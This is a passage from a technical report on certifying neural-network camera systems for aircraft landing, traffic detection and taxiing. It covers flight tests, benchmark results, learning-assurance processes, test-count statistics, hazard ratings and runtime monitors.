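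Seven approaches are very few, and both unfamiliar runways were at the same airport. Even if all seven had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been about one in three. The flights were more useful for finding kinds of failure that the developers could then work on. In cruise, for example, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with a marked start and end. On the first approach to Vero Beach 12R, the runway width in the database was slightly off, so the height and distance estimates came out too low, while the approach angle stayed within the 0.3 degrees.

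On the evening flight, the FAA's pilots reported that the system failed to detect the runway when they could see it themselves. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure of at most 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the view from the cockpit. The last landing was outside the system's stated limits, so the failure did not breach its specification. The prototype's check for rejecting unfamiliar images was also not ready, and Daedalean had switched it off.

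### Runway detection in 2026

Airliner manufacturers are interested in the same approach. In its ATTOL project (Autonomous Taxi, Take-off and Landing), Airbus set out to equip a test airliner with sensors, actuators and computers, and its Wayfinder team trained a network to find the runway. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* argues that aircraft meant to land themselves almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment.

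Companies seldom publish their images or their networks, which makes their results hard to compare. A group of mostly French institutions, including Airbus and Thales, therefore maintains an open collection called LARD. The first version, from 2023, combined pictures from Google Earth with a smaller set of real landing footage and covered only airports with a single runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have several runways. It has about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

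Synthetic images are easy to label because the virtual camera's position is known. But the position of the same runway can differ by several metres between image sources, enough to make a label useless, so the team had to measure the runway corners separately in each source.

The benchmark covers only the first stage, finding the runway and drawing a box around it. Bougacha and colleagues tested YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, two versions of a widely used family of fast object detectors, on airports that were absent from the training images. They scored the models by mean average precision, which combines how many runways a model finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. A perfect score is 1. A box counts as correct if it fits the true box closely enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The main YOLOv8 model scored 0.97 when the required fit was 50%,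 0.81 when it was 75%, and 0.70 when averaged over a range of looser and stricter requirements.

The model nearly always finds the runway but is less reliable about exactly where its edges are. Distance probably accounts for much of this, though Bougacha and colleagues leave a breakdown by distance to later work. Their images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a 45-metre runway 6 km away is about 7 pixels wide. At that size, a box one pixel too far to the side has a fit of 75%, and a box two pixels off has a fit of only 56%. At 1 km the runway is about 40 pixels wide, and the same two-pixel error still leaves a fit of 90%. In a two-stage system, a loose box at long range is tolerable as long as the crop still contains the whole runway.

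The developers' choice of which runways to label also affects what a model detects. Every trained model has an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, which here includes a cone of normal approach positions in front of each runway. One YOLOv8 model learned to mark only runways for which the aircraft was inside the cone, while a second also learned to mark those for which it was slightly outside. The second model found 95% of the runways just beyond the limits, compared with 57% for the first, but scored 0.63 inside the limits, compared with 0.70. Part of that drop arises because the score counts the extra detections as mistakes. The stricter model seems preferable for landing guidance, where a neighbouring runway is a distraction, but software that alerts the crew when they are lining up with the wrong runway needs to detect the neighbouring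 one.

The most important result is that a model can do poorly on images from a source that was not in its training set. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLOv11 models on different combinations of the five sources. The model trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, apparently because it had adapted to how that simulator draws runways. Models trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS transferred well to each other, because both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but less well to the simulators. The model trained on all five sources had the best average.

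All these tests used synthetic images, so they do not measure how much performance falls on real ones. If a model can fail when moved between simulators, a good score in simulation is weak evidence of how it will perform with a real camera and a dirty lens. The benchmark also includes no bad weather or night scenes, although its two flight simulators could produce both. Daedalean's 200,000 real images were expensive, but they avoid much of the problem of relying on synthetic ones.

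### Other aircraft

Finding another aircraft requires much the same first stage. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examine a Daedalean system for detecting traffic. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their runway detector can be regarded as the same system, a network that draws boxes, followed by a conventional tracker. PilotEye brings traffic detection to the cockpits of light aircraft and helicopters. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, the American avionics maker Avidyne supplies the computer and Daedalean the network, and Avidyne applied for US approval in December 2021.

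PilotEye's basic setup has three cameras. Helicopter operators might add a fourth, pointed downwards to find landing sites, according to the journalist Hughes in the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International. The pilot can zoom in on traffic with a tablet, and the makers intend eventually to connect the system to an autopilot to help avoid collisions. Its range is 2 miles (3.2 km) for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, and a few hundred yards for a drone of up to 9 kg, according to the magazine.

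Whether that is enough depends on the closing speed. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 100 knots each would close a 3.2 km gap in about 31 seconds, enough for a pilot to look, find the other aircraft and turn. An aircraft flying at 100 knots towards a hovering drone 300 yards away has about five seconds, so for small drones PilotEye gives at best a last-moment alert. In *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, Warwick reports a longer range of up to 2.5 nautical miles for traffic in tests on two Leonardo helicopters. That would give the two light aircraft about 45 seconds.

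Judging the distance to another aircraft is harder than judging the distance to a runway, because the software can look up the runway's width in a database but not the size of an unknown aircraft. A Cessna with an 11-metre wingspan at 3.2 km spans the same angle as an airliner with a 34-metre wingspan at 10 km. To judge distance with one camera, the software must recognise the type of aircraft or measure how quickly its image grows. If it can do neither, it can still help by showing the pilot where to look.

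Helicopters often land where there is no runway. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) describes flights of a Bell OH-58 helicopter with Daedalean's software connected to displays from the American manufacturer Moog. The software worked out the helicopter's position from features on the ground, without GPS, and identified suitable landing zones by itself. The account reads like promotion and gives no error rates. The method also needs preparation. The Leonardo trials relied on earlier survey flights that had mapped hundreds of thousands of landscape features along two routes.

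### On the runway and the taxiway

Daedalean's guidance stops before touchdown, but a camera can also help steer the aircraft along the runway afterwards. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical system of this kind to work out how one could argue for its safety. Three cameras each feed a small network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The designers shrank each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple enough for a mathematical checking tool to analyse.

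Even this network works reasonably well by day, but its accuracy depends heavily on lighting. A version trained only on morning images had a squared error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. Training on images from all conditions cut the night error to about 16, still four to six times the daytime figures. All the images show a single runway in X-Plane, the simulator whose images transferred worst in the LARD tests, so the network could do even worse on a real runway.

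During taxiing, the system must also detect obstacles, which vary in shape far more than runways do. According to EASA's 2024 paper, Boeing planned to add cameras to the laser scanner of its experimental auto-taxi system, to classify objects and help predict what they will do. A laser scanner measures the distance to an object directly, but it is little help in distinguishing a parked trailer from a tug about to pull out.

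On a flat taxiway, a camera can estimate an object's distance from the angle between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground. For a camera 6 metres up, that angle is about 3.4 degrees for an object 100 metres ahead. If the nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, the object appears to be 117 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, the maximum in EASA's description, needs about 110 metres to stop, assuming two seconds to confirm the obstacle and moderate braking at 1.5 m/s². At 10 knots, the limit in turns, it needs about 19 metres. On a straight taxiway at 30 knots, the 17-metre error could therefore make an obstacle within the stopping distance appear to be beyond it, which is a good reason to keep the laser scanner even after adding cameras.

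## What must a manufacturer show before a trained system can be approved?

To get a landing camera approved, a manufacturer must show good test results and give the regulator a reason to expect the same results on later flights. For ordinary software, it does this by accounting for every line of code. Nobody can do the same for a neural network's internal numbers, so EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance as a substitute. This is a planned process for showing that a trained model meets its requirements and works on data it has not seen. It is not yet binding, and the related industry standard, ED-324, is still a draft.

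### Tracing every line of code

Makers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. The developer starts from what the aircraft needs and writes increasingly detailed requirements until a programmer can turn each one into code without guessing. The developer must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code to a requirement.

Suppose a terrain warning must sound when the aircraft is within 30 seconds of a hill. One detailed requirement gives the formula for the time remaining, and another covers what happens when the map has no data for the area ahead. A reviewer can trace these requirements to the code to check that the code handles the missing-map case. The reviewer can also trace the code back to the requirements, and might find a few lines that silence the warning below 100 feet and belong to no requirement. They may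 be left over from a test, and nobody has decided whether they are safe.

Testers write tests from the requirements, then record which lines of code the tests run. A line that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule like "sound the alert if the wheels are up and the height is below 500 feet", that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false, a different one each time.

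This gives confidence because people can read every part of the program and explain what it is for.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The network that measures the runway's shape in Daedalean's system has about 2.25 million internal numbers, and the system runs four copies with different values. Balduzzi and colleagues give a sample requirement that the network output the geometry of the runway in the picture. An engineer can trace that requirement to the network as a whole but not to individual numbers within it, because no single number corresponds to a feature such as the runway's left edge.

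The code that runs the network is easy to trace because it mostly multiplies and adds, but it is the same code whether the network is good or useless. Processing a single image executes nearly all of it, so the usual measure of test coverage is close to 100% after one test and provides almost no evidence that the network works well.

Daedalean sorted the requirements into separate groups. Some concern the software that runs the network, which must finish one pass in under 5 milliseconds, and these follow DO-178C as usual. Others concern the data. For example, the network must work on pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140 and a contrast between 25 and 95, and such requirements determine which pictures the team collects. The labelled pictures in effect replace the detailed requirements, because each one specifies the right output for one input, but they will not include the pictures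 the network sees in flight.

A developer can still trace a model's history. Daedalean permanently stores every flight recording, batch of labels, dataset and trained model, each with its own digital fingerprint and those of the items used to make it. If someone finds that the labels for one airport are wrong, the team can identify every model that learned from them. The records don't explain why a model made a particular mistake, however. When the prototype mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, the team could list every training image from the records but couldn't identify the ones responsible.

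Repairing a trained system also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer changes a few lines and retests what depends on them. Retraining changes all the model's parameters at once, so the earlier test results no longer apply. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* notes that the agency may need new guidance on which changes to a trained model count as major and which training records a manufacturer must keep.

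Paul and colleagues use a different approach for their hypothetical runway alignment system. The developer argues that the product has three "overarching properties" instead of tracing its code. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that any part the specification does not call for does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the foundation for approving software that existing standards do not fit. Innocuity looks hardest to show for a network, since nobody can separate its needed parts from its unneeded ones. Paul and colleagues' argument relies partly on things outside the network, including a requirement on the flight management system that receives its output.

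### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw ordinary development as a V. The left side goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of larger and larger pieces. They draw a trained model's development as a W, two Vs side by side, because the model goes through this process twice. Developers first train and check it on their own computers, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and check it there.

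EASA and Daedalean introduced the W in their first joint report, published in 2020. Cima and colleagues completed the work on the W's steps in the second report. Balduzzi and colleagues then took the runway system through the process for the FAA. This was a walk-through rather than a full certification exercise, and it shows fairly clearly which evidence is easy to produce.

**Requirements and operational design domain.** The developer first agrees a plan with the regulator for meeting each objective, then writes the requirements. The most important requirements set the limits of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. "A clear day" is too vague to test, so Daedalean replaced it with measurable quantities, including six for the aircraft's position and attitude, the height and direction of the sun, the season, the weather, the runway's size and markings,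 and the surrounding terrain. The evidence at this step is the list of quantities, the permitted range of each, and an argument that the list leaves out nothing important. A full analysis also estimates how often each combination of conditions will occur in service.

**Data collection.** The developer must show that the pictures cover this domain. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position quantities into ten intervals, making 1,000 boxes, and found pictures in about 700 of them. The empty boxes were mostly approaches too dangerous to fly for practice, such as steep ones from far off to the side. They also found too few pictures in poor weather, none of runways wider than 50 metres and none in deserts.

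The 70% figure depends heavily on how finely the team divides the domain. Splitting each of the six position and attitude quantities into ten ranges would make a million boxes. With about 230,000 pictures, at least three-quarters of them would be empty, however carefully the team planned its flights. Developers fill some of the gaps with synthetic pictures or altered real ones, and must then show that these are close enough to what the camera would see.

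**Labelling.** One team labels the pictures and another inspects a random sample from each batch. The inspectors may only accept or reject the whole batch, because correcting the mistakes they found would fix the sample and leave the rest of the batch unchanged. Consistent mistakes are the most dangerous kind. If the labellers always mark the start of the runway ten metres too far along, the network learns the same error, and the test doesn't reveal it because the test labels are wrong in the same way. Comparing labels with an independent source, such as the aircraft's GPS track, can expose such mistakes.

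The team then splits the pictures into a training set for the network to learn from, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set kept aside for the end. Daedalean leaves the test recordings unlabelled until then so that nobody can use them early. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If that team's pictures look nothing like the developers', the domain was defined ambiguously.

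For training, the evidence is a record of every attempt, with targets that the team fixed in advance. Balduzzi and colleagues describe four attempts at training a network to find runways. In the first, the network kept improving on the training pictures while getting worse on the validation pictures, a sign that it was memorising. The team simplified the network and varied the pictures more, but it then did poorly on both sets. The third attempt did about equally well on both sets but missed the target, and the fourth reached it. Each comparison makes the validation set less useful as an independent check, because the developers keep whatever happens to score well on it, so the final check needs fresh data. Cima and colleagues found the first joint report's wording misleading on this point and clarified that the test set has no part in the training cycle.

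**Checks on the trained model.** The developers run the chosen model on the test set, study its worst errors and look for patterns in them. Daedalean had not prepared a test set for this project, so it used the validation pictures. The table gives a partly trained version's errors in the angle between the runway's edges, which determines the height estimate. The last column gives the share of errors that fell within the margin the network predicted, which should be about 68% if the margins are accurate.

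| Validation pictures | Median error | Error exceeded by 5% of pictures | Errors within the stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training flights | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| New approaches, familiar runway in Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| New approaches, familiar runway at Buochs, Switzerland | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| New approaches, familiar runway at Brno, Czech Republic | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
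| Runways absent from the training data | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

The first row is almost worthless as evidence, because many of its frames were taken a fraction of a second before or after one the network trained on. The last row, for unfamiliar runways, matters most. The typical error there was about four times as large, and the network was far too confident. For an aircraft 200 metres above a 45-metre-wide runway, an error of 1.7 degrees shifts the height estimate from a single picture by 25 to 30 metres. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the runways it trained on and needed more data, a simpler design or more varied pictures.

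They also blurred parts of the picture to check which ones the network relied on. Blurring the runway generally increased the error much more than blurring everything else, and the network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and the horizon. A network that relied on a nearby hangar would have failed this check even if its scores were excellent. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network can rely on the right parts of the picture and still measure badly.

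A manufacturer must record each change it makes to a trained model to run it on the flight computer, and the effect of that change. Developers train models on racks of graphics processors, but the aircraft needs a smaller computer with predictable timing. They therefore translate the model into another format, and may round its numbers or remove some of them so that it runs faster. Rounding from 32 bits to 8, for instance, cuts the memory needed to a quarter but leaves each number only 256 possible values.

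Daedalean avoided much of this problem in its prototype by using a commercial graphics processor and the Linux operating system, neither of which it meant to certify. Graphics processors run thousands of operations in parallel, and their makers disclose little of the design, which makes their timing hard to guarantee. In 2024, Cima and colleagues added an appendix on the challenges of making graphics processors comply with EASA's guidance on aircraft electronics and multi-core processors.

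**Checks on the converted model.** The developers run all the datasets again through the converted model on the flight computer and measure its accuracy, running time and memory use. If the evidence of accuracy comes from these tests, the manufacturer has less need to prove that the training software, which was not written to aviation standards, worked correctly.

Independent reviewers check the records to confirm that no test image influenced the training and that the data meet the requirements. They also look for differences between the development computers and those on the aircraft that nobody has accounted for.

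**System tests.** Finally, the manufacturer tests the whole system against its original requirements, in normal and abnormal conditions. These tests include flights, like those in Florida, and simulations. Once the size and spread of the network's errors are known, a computer can simulate approaches, add random errors with the same distribution and measure how well the filter smooths them. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated approaches. The method is easy to run, but they assumed that the error in each picture was independent of the error in the one before. Averaging 12 independent pictures, taken over two seconds, would cut the random error by a factor of about 3.5. If an error typically lasts longer than two seconds, averaging reduces it very little.

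### How many approaches are enough?

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of approaches, the chance that it gets through *n* independent approaches without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

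Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 approaches without a failure, and demonstrating one in 100,000 takes 300,000. A single failure in those 300,000 approaches raises the number needed to about 470,000. The rate of one in 100,000 is the limit for a major failure on a large aeroplane, if one counts one approach per flight hour. Daedalean collected just over 40 approaches in Florida in six hours of flying, or about nine minutes each. At that pace, 300,000 approaches take 45,000 flight hours, or four and a half years for ten aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year.

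The 540 or so pictures from one approach are nearly identical, so if glare hides the runway in one, it will probably hide it in the next. The camera takes 300,000 pictures in about 14 hours, but they provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent tests would.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors persist for about three seconds, or some 18 pictures, so one approach is worth roughly 30 independent pictures. Even 30 is too high, because their calculation first subtracts the average error of each approach, which removes any error that stays constant throughout the descent. It would therefore miss a network that consistently misreads one runway's edges. When testing whether the system fails on an approach, the safe choice is to count each approach as a single sample.

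Approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon are also not independent. A test of whether the system works on unfamiliar runways should count each runway as one sample, and the world has fewer than 300,000 runways.

### What theoretical bounds add

Another kind of evidence, the generalisation bound, comes from learning theory. It is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, a model's average error on new data exceeds its average error on the data at hand by at most a stated margin. The margin shrinks as the amount of data grows.

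Some bounds on a model's error on new data are calculated from the model's complexity. The margin is wide for a model that could have memorised its training data, and modern networks often have more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than training examples, so the resulting guarantees are true but weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a result for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which theory guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that achieved 65%.

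The other family works from test results and needs no knowledge of what is inside the model. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a test set of a million pictures and derived narrow limits on the network's average error. They acknowledge that it was optimistic to assume the errors in such a large set would match those in their much smaller validation sets. They also assumed that the errors follow a bell curve, although their plots depart from one at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are. They left out one runway whose errors were consistently off to one side, because it would have skewed the later analysis. That is defensible in a demonstration, but a regulator reviewing an application for approval would ask about the excluded runway first.

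Collecting a million pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, or roughly 1,850 approaches, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. If the system failed on none of those approaches, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim of no better than about one failure in 600 approaches.

Generalization bounds can help a developer estimate how much data to collect and detect a model that is too complex for its data. They can also support a claim about average accuracy on single pictures, which the filter's designers need. But they don't cover rare failures unless the data include them, and they assume that the test pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the flights in service.

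### Hazard analysis of the landing system

The amount of evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what a failure could do. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the landing system's failures twice, once for a display that advises a pilot and once for an aircraft that lands itself with no human involved.

| Failure | Display for a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance disappears and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
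| Guidance disappears without any indication | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong without any indication | Major | Catastrophic |
| The system's self-monitoring stops working | Major | Catastrophic |
| Development assurance level for guidance and monitoring | C | A |

The network and its errors are the same in both columns. The ratings differ because in the first column a pilot is looking out of the window on a clear day, and Balduzzi and colleagues assume that this pilot will notice wrong guidance and correct the approach.

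EASA takes the more cautious view that even the display could contribute to a hazardous failure. There is a case for this, because in the worst permitted haze, with 4 km visibility, the pilot can barely see the runway when the guidance starts 3.7 km out, and has little to check the guidance against. The difference in rating matters a lot in practice, because a hazardous failure normally calls for level B, which EASA will not at first accept for trained models.

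Balduzzi and colleagues also traced how wrong guidance could reach the pilot without any indication, which requires the function that should report the error to fail too. The guidance could be wrong, for example, because the system locks on to the wrong runway or something that is not a runway, continues on an old estimate after losing sight of the runway, or uses a wrong runway width from the database, or because the pilot selects the wrong runway. Better training data would not prevent the last two. In the Florida tests, the width in the database was slightly wrong.

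### Lowering the demand on the network

A designer can reduce the level of assurance a trained network needs by adding an independent check, so that a hazardous failure occurs only if both fail. In that case ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows the developer to build both to level C instead of building one to level B. A trained model could then be part of a function whose failure would be hazardous and still stay within EASA's limit.

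A separate runtime monitor, a function that checks the network's output in flight and can withhold it, also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the network gives wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one wrong result in 100. The pilot then sees undetected wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000. Demonstrating the network's error rate takes 3,000 approaches without wrong guidance, instead of the 300,000 needed without a monitor. Demonstrating the monitor's miss rate takes 300 cases of wrong guidance, which engineers can create on purpose.

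The case for using a monitor depends on its being independent of the network it checks. Comparing the camera's answer with satellite positioning seems a good choice, because glare affects only the camera and jamming only the satellite signal. But if both systems use the same runway database, one wrong entry can make both wrong. Running four copies of the network provides less independence, since all four were trained on the same images. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to study and justify how differently the copies fail.

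Manufacturers can also reduce what they must show by narrowing the system's function. A system that stops giving guidance 0.3 nautical miles from the runway cannot mislead a pilot in the last 100 feet of descent. Limiting use to daylight reduces the number of conditions to cover and the consequences of an error, but makes the system less useful.

### Can anyone prove that the data are representative?

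EASA's first concept paper set objectives for learning assurance, but in several areas it left open how an applicant could meet them. The agency therefore started the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), in which a consortium led by Airbus Protect studied whether data are complete and representative, how well models generalise, and how robust they are, meaning how little their answers change when the input changes slightly.

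According to EASA, the consortium surveyed existing methods, tried the promising ones on toy problems and then applied them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, collision avoidance for drones, and finding damage in maintenance images. The final report of May 2024 recommends a development pipeline for carrying out the W-shaped process. The project's main result is therefore a procedure, which helps applicants who previously had only objectives. None of the tasks involves a landing camera, and some methods will transfer to one less well than others. The drone task uses a few numbers such as distance and speed, so a tool can examine whole ranges of input and prove that the output stays within limits. A camera image has at least thousands of pixels, which makes such a proof much harder.

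A deeper objection is that no method can prove that data are representative. Data are complete if they cover every part of the operational design domain, and representative if the conditions in them also occur in the same proportions as in service. Nobody can check those proportions before the system enters service, because nobody yet knows what it will meet. People also draw up the list of conditions, and they can leave things out. A dataset can cover every listed sun angle, weather condition and runway width and still contain no river with two bridges, because nobody thought to list rivers.

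Ordinary software has the same weakness, because no one can prove that a list of written requirements is complete. Accidents have happened because software did exactly what an incomplete requirement specified. Regulators still approve such software on the basis of a disciplined search for gaps. This only partly justifies approving trained systems the same way, because a reviewer can notice a missing case by reading a requirement but can hardly do so by looking through 200,000 pictures.

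Developers can look for gaps in the training data without first listing every condition. Recording pictures takes much less work than labelling them, so a team can record far more than it could label and use software to group them by appearance. Groups with no counterpart in the training data show where to collect more. The blurring test can expose a network that depends on something nobody listed, and a runtime monitor can withhold guidance when a picture looks unlike the training data. These methods don't prove that the training data are representative, but together they make a large unnoticed gap less likely and limit its effects. That seems a reasonable basis for approving a daytime display used by an attentive pilot, but it is a poor basis for claiming a failure rate of one in a billion.

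Use in service can supply some of the missing evidence. If 1,000 light aircraft carried a display-only version and each made 300 approaches a year, they would make 300,000 approaches in the first year, in the mix of conditions pilots actually fly in. The manufacturer would have to record these approaches and compare the guidance with an independent measurement of the aircraft's position to find failures that no pilot reported. It would also have to avoid retraining the network during this period, because that would restart the count.

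## How can a trained system notice its own mistakes in flight?

Testing before approval cannot find every mistake a trained model will make, so the system also needs to catch mistakes during the approach. Simple software can reject an estimate that jumps about or has a wide margin of error, but the dangerous mistakes look normal. For example, if the network places the runway 200 metres too close and reports a margin of error of one pixel, the pilot sees a steady, believable display.

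Networks make confident errors because they learn to estimate their error margins from the same images they learn everything else from. Daedalean's network was far too confident on unfamiliar runways, where its errors were also largest and the pilot most needed reliable margins.

When a runtime monitor detects a problem, the safest general response is to remove the guidance and tell the pilot that it has gone. Balduzzi and colleagues rated losing guidance in this way a minor failure, even for an aircraft landing itself. Leaving doubtful guidance on the screen with a warning flag is riskier, because the pilot may keep following it. A call to go around makes sense when the aircraft is low and the crew have nothing else to land by, but on a clear day the pilot of a light aircraft can look out and land.

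### Checking the runway's corners against each other

A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and usually receives more. If one signal is bad, no single position fits all the measurements, and the receiver can detect the conflict by itself. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a camera.

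One runway-detection network marks the four corners of the runway and gives a margin of error for each. The corners provide eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers needed to describe the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the marked corners, then calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there. It divides each difference between the marked and calculated coordinates by the network's margin, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors are normally distributed, with the network's margins as standard deviations, the total exceeds about 9 on one picture in 100 and about 23 on one in 100,000. A total above such a threshold means that something is probably wrong.

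The check depends on realistic margins, because margins that are too narrow raise constant false alarms and margins that are too wide let errors through. Training therefore penalises the network for being wrong with a narrow margin and for giving a wider margin than necessary. On images from the first LARD collection, the corners were off by 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average, and the margins were slightly too narrow. Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use. They chose the validation images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation, and the margins might be less accurate on a new runway.

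To test the check, the far end of the runway was moved by 184 metres in the network's ordinary predictions, copying a mistake the network had made. The check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. This is good evidence that it can detect one kind of error, the kind that distorts the runway's shape. The check gets weaker as the corners' errors become more alike, and it fails completely if all the corners shift together in a way that another aircraft position would explain. A network that locked on to a parallel runway of the same size would probably pass, because those corners do form a runway.

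The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is another weak point. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add error margins to a network after training without changing its predictions, so earlier accuracy tests stay valid. In tests mainly on photographs of people, in which the network marks joints, large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. For one network, a curve with heavier tails cut the average gap between stated and observed coverage from 0.060 to 0.002. The method can also discard the least certain points, about one in six. On a runway with four marked corners, dropping one would leave six measurements for six unknowns, with none spare to check the result.

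### How large an error can still get through?

Guidance that passes the check can still be inaccurate. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate a protection level, a limit that the position error should stay within, at a stated probability, even if the check misses a wrong corner. The software looks for the worst case, the corner error that moves the calculated position most while disturbing the fit least. If the protection level is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew use other instruments.

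In a simulation with a 3 km runway and typical errors of one pixel, using the runway's four corners gave a protection level of more than 400 metres along the flight path from 1 km away. Using 20 points along the runway's edges cut it to about 32 metres. At 2 km on a normal slope, when the aircraft is only about 105 metres up, four corners gave protection levels of more than 700 metres along the path and 24 to 52 metres sideways and vertically, which is too loose for landing.

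Another improvement was to get the aircraft's orientation from other sensors and use the camera only to find the aircraft's position. At 2 km, the limits fell to under 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. On a three-degree slope, a 140-metre error in distance shifts the displayed slope by about 7 metres, which is tolerable at that range.

These figures involve no real pictures, and they assume that each point fails once in 10,000 pictures, independently of the others. Neural networks have no fault records to support such a number, as satellite navigation does. The assumption of independence matters most for the 20-point result, because a patch of glare could spoil several neighbouring points at once.

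### Widening the box until it usually fits

The earlier stage of a landing system draws a box around the runway, and if the box cuts off one end, the second network never receives those corners. Conformal prediction protects against this by widening the boxes until they contain the whole runway in a chosen proportion of cases.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, aimed to cover the whole runway in 70% of cases. They took labelled calibration images outside the training set and measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short of the true one. Splitting the 30% allowance for failure over four sides gives 7.5% per side, so for each side they found the shortfall that only 7.5% of cases exceeded and moved that side of every later box outward by that amount. The method assumes that later images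 come from the same mix as the calibration images, but nothing about the network or the shape of its errors.

The widened boxes covered the runway in 74% to 77% of cases and extended an average of 7 to 12 pixels further on each side. The two detectors had scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, but only about 1 when the score also required the box to contain the entire runway. Widening the boxes raised that to between 53 and 57. A detector that scores well on the usual measure can therefore cut off part of the runway nearly every time, at least by a pixel or two.

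A 70% target is far too low for an aircraft. For 99.9%, the method would have to find the shortfall that only one case in 4,000 exceeds, which takes about 4,000 independent calibration images. Frames from the same approach are not independent, so the images would have to come from thousands of approaches. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be nearly perfect on clear days and poor in haze, and the pilot would get no warning when it was poor. The method gives a fair margin of error but does not detect individual mistakes.

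### Three monitors on the same task

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors designed to detect mistakes. They trained a small runway detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of those images, counting missed runways, false runways and badly fitting boxes.

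One monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. Another measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training. The last checks the values in the network's final internal layer and rejects detections that fall outside the ranges correct detections produced in training. The table gives each result as a share of all test images.

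| Monitor | Wrong output rejected | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal numbers | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors halved the number of wrong outputs, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do it. Rejecting that many at random would have cut wrong outputs to about 12% of all images. Of the outputs the monitors accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The picture monitor did barely better than chance. The internal monitor did about twice as well as chance, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting a tenth of the images.

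The comparison is slightly unfair because the position monitor is meant to reject images outside the stated conditions even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate each type, but they still conclude that monitors like these reject too much for safety-critical use.

### Looking inside the network

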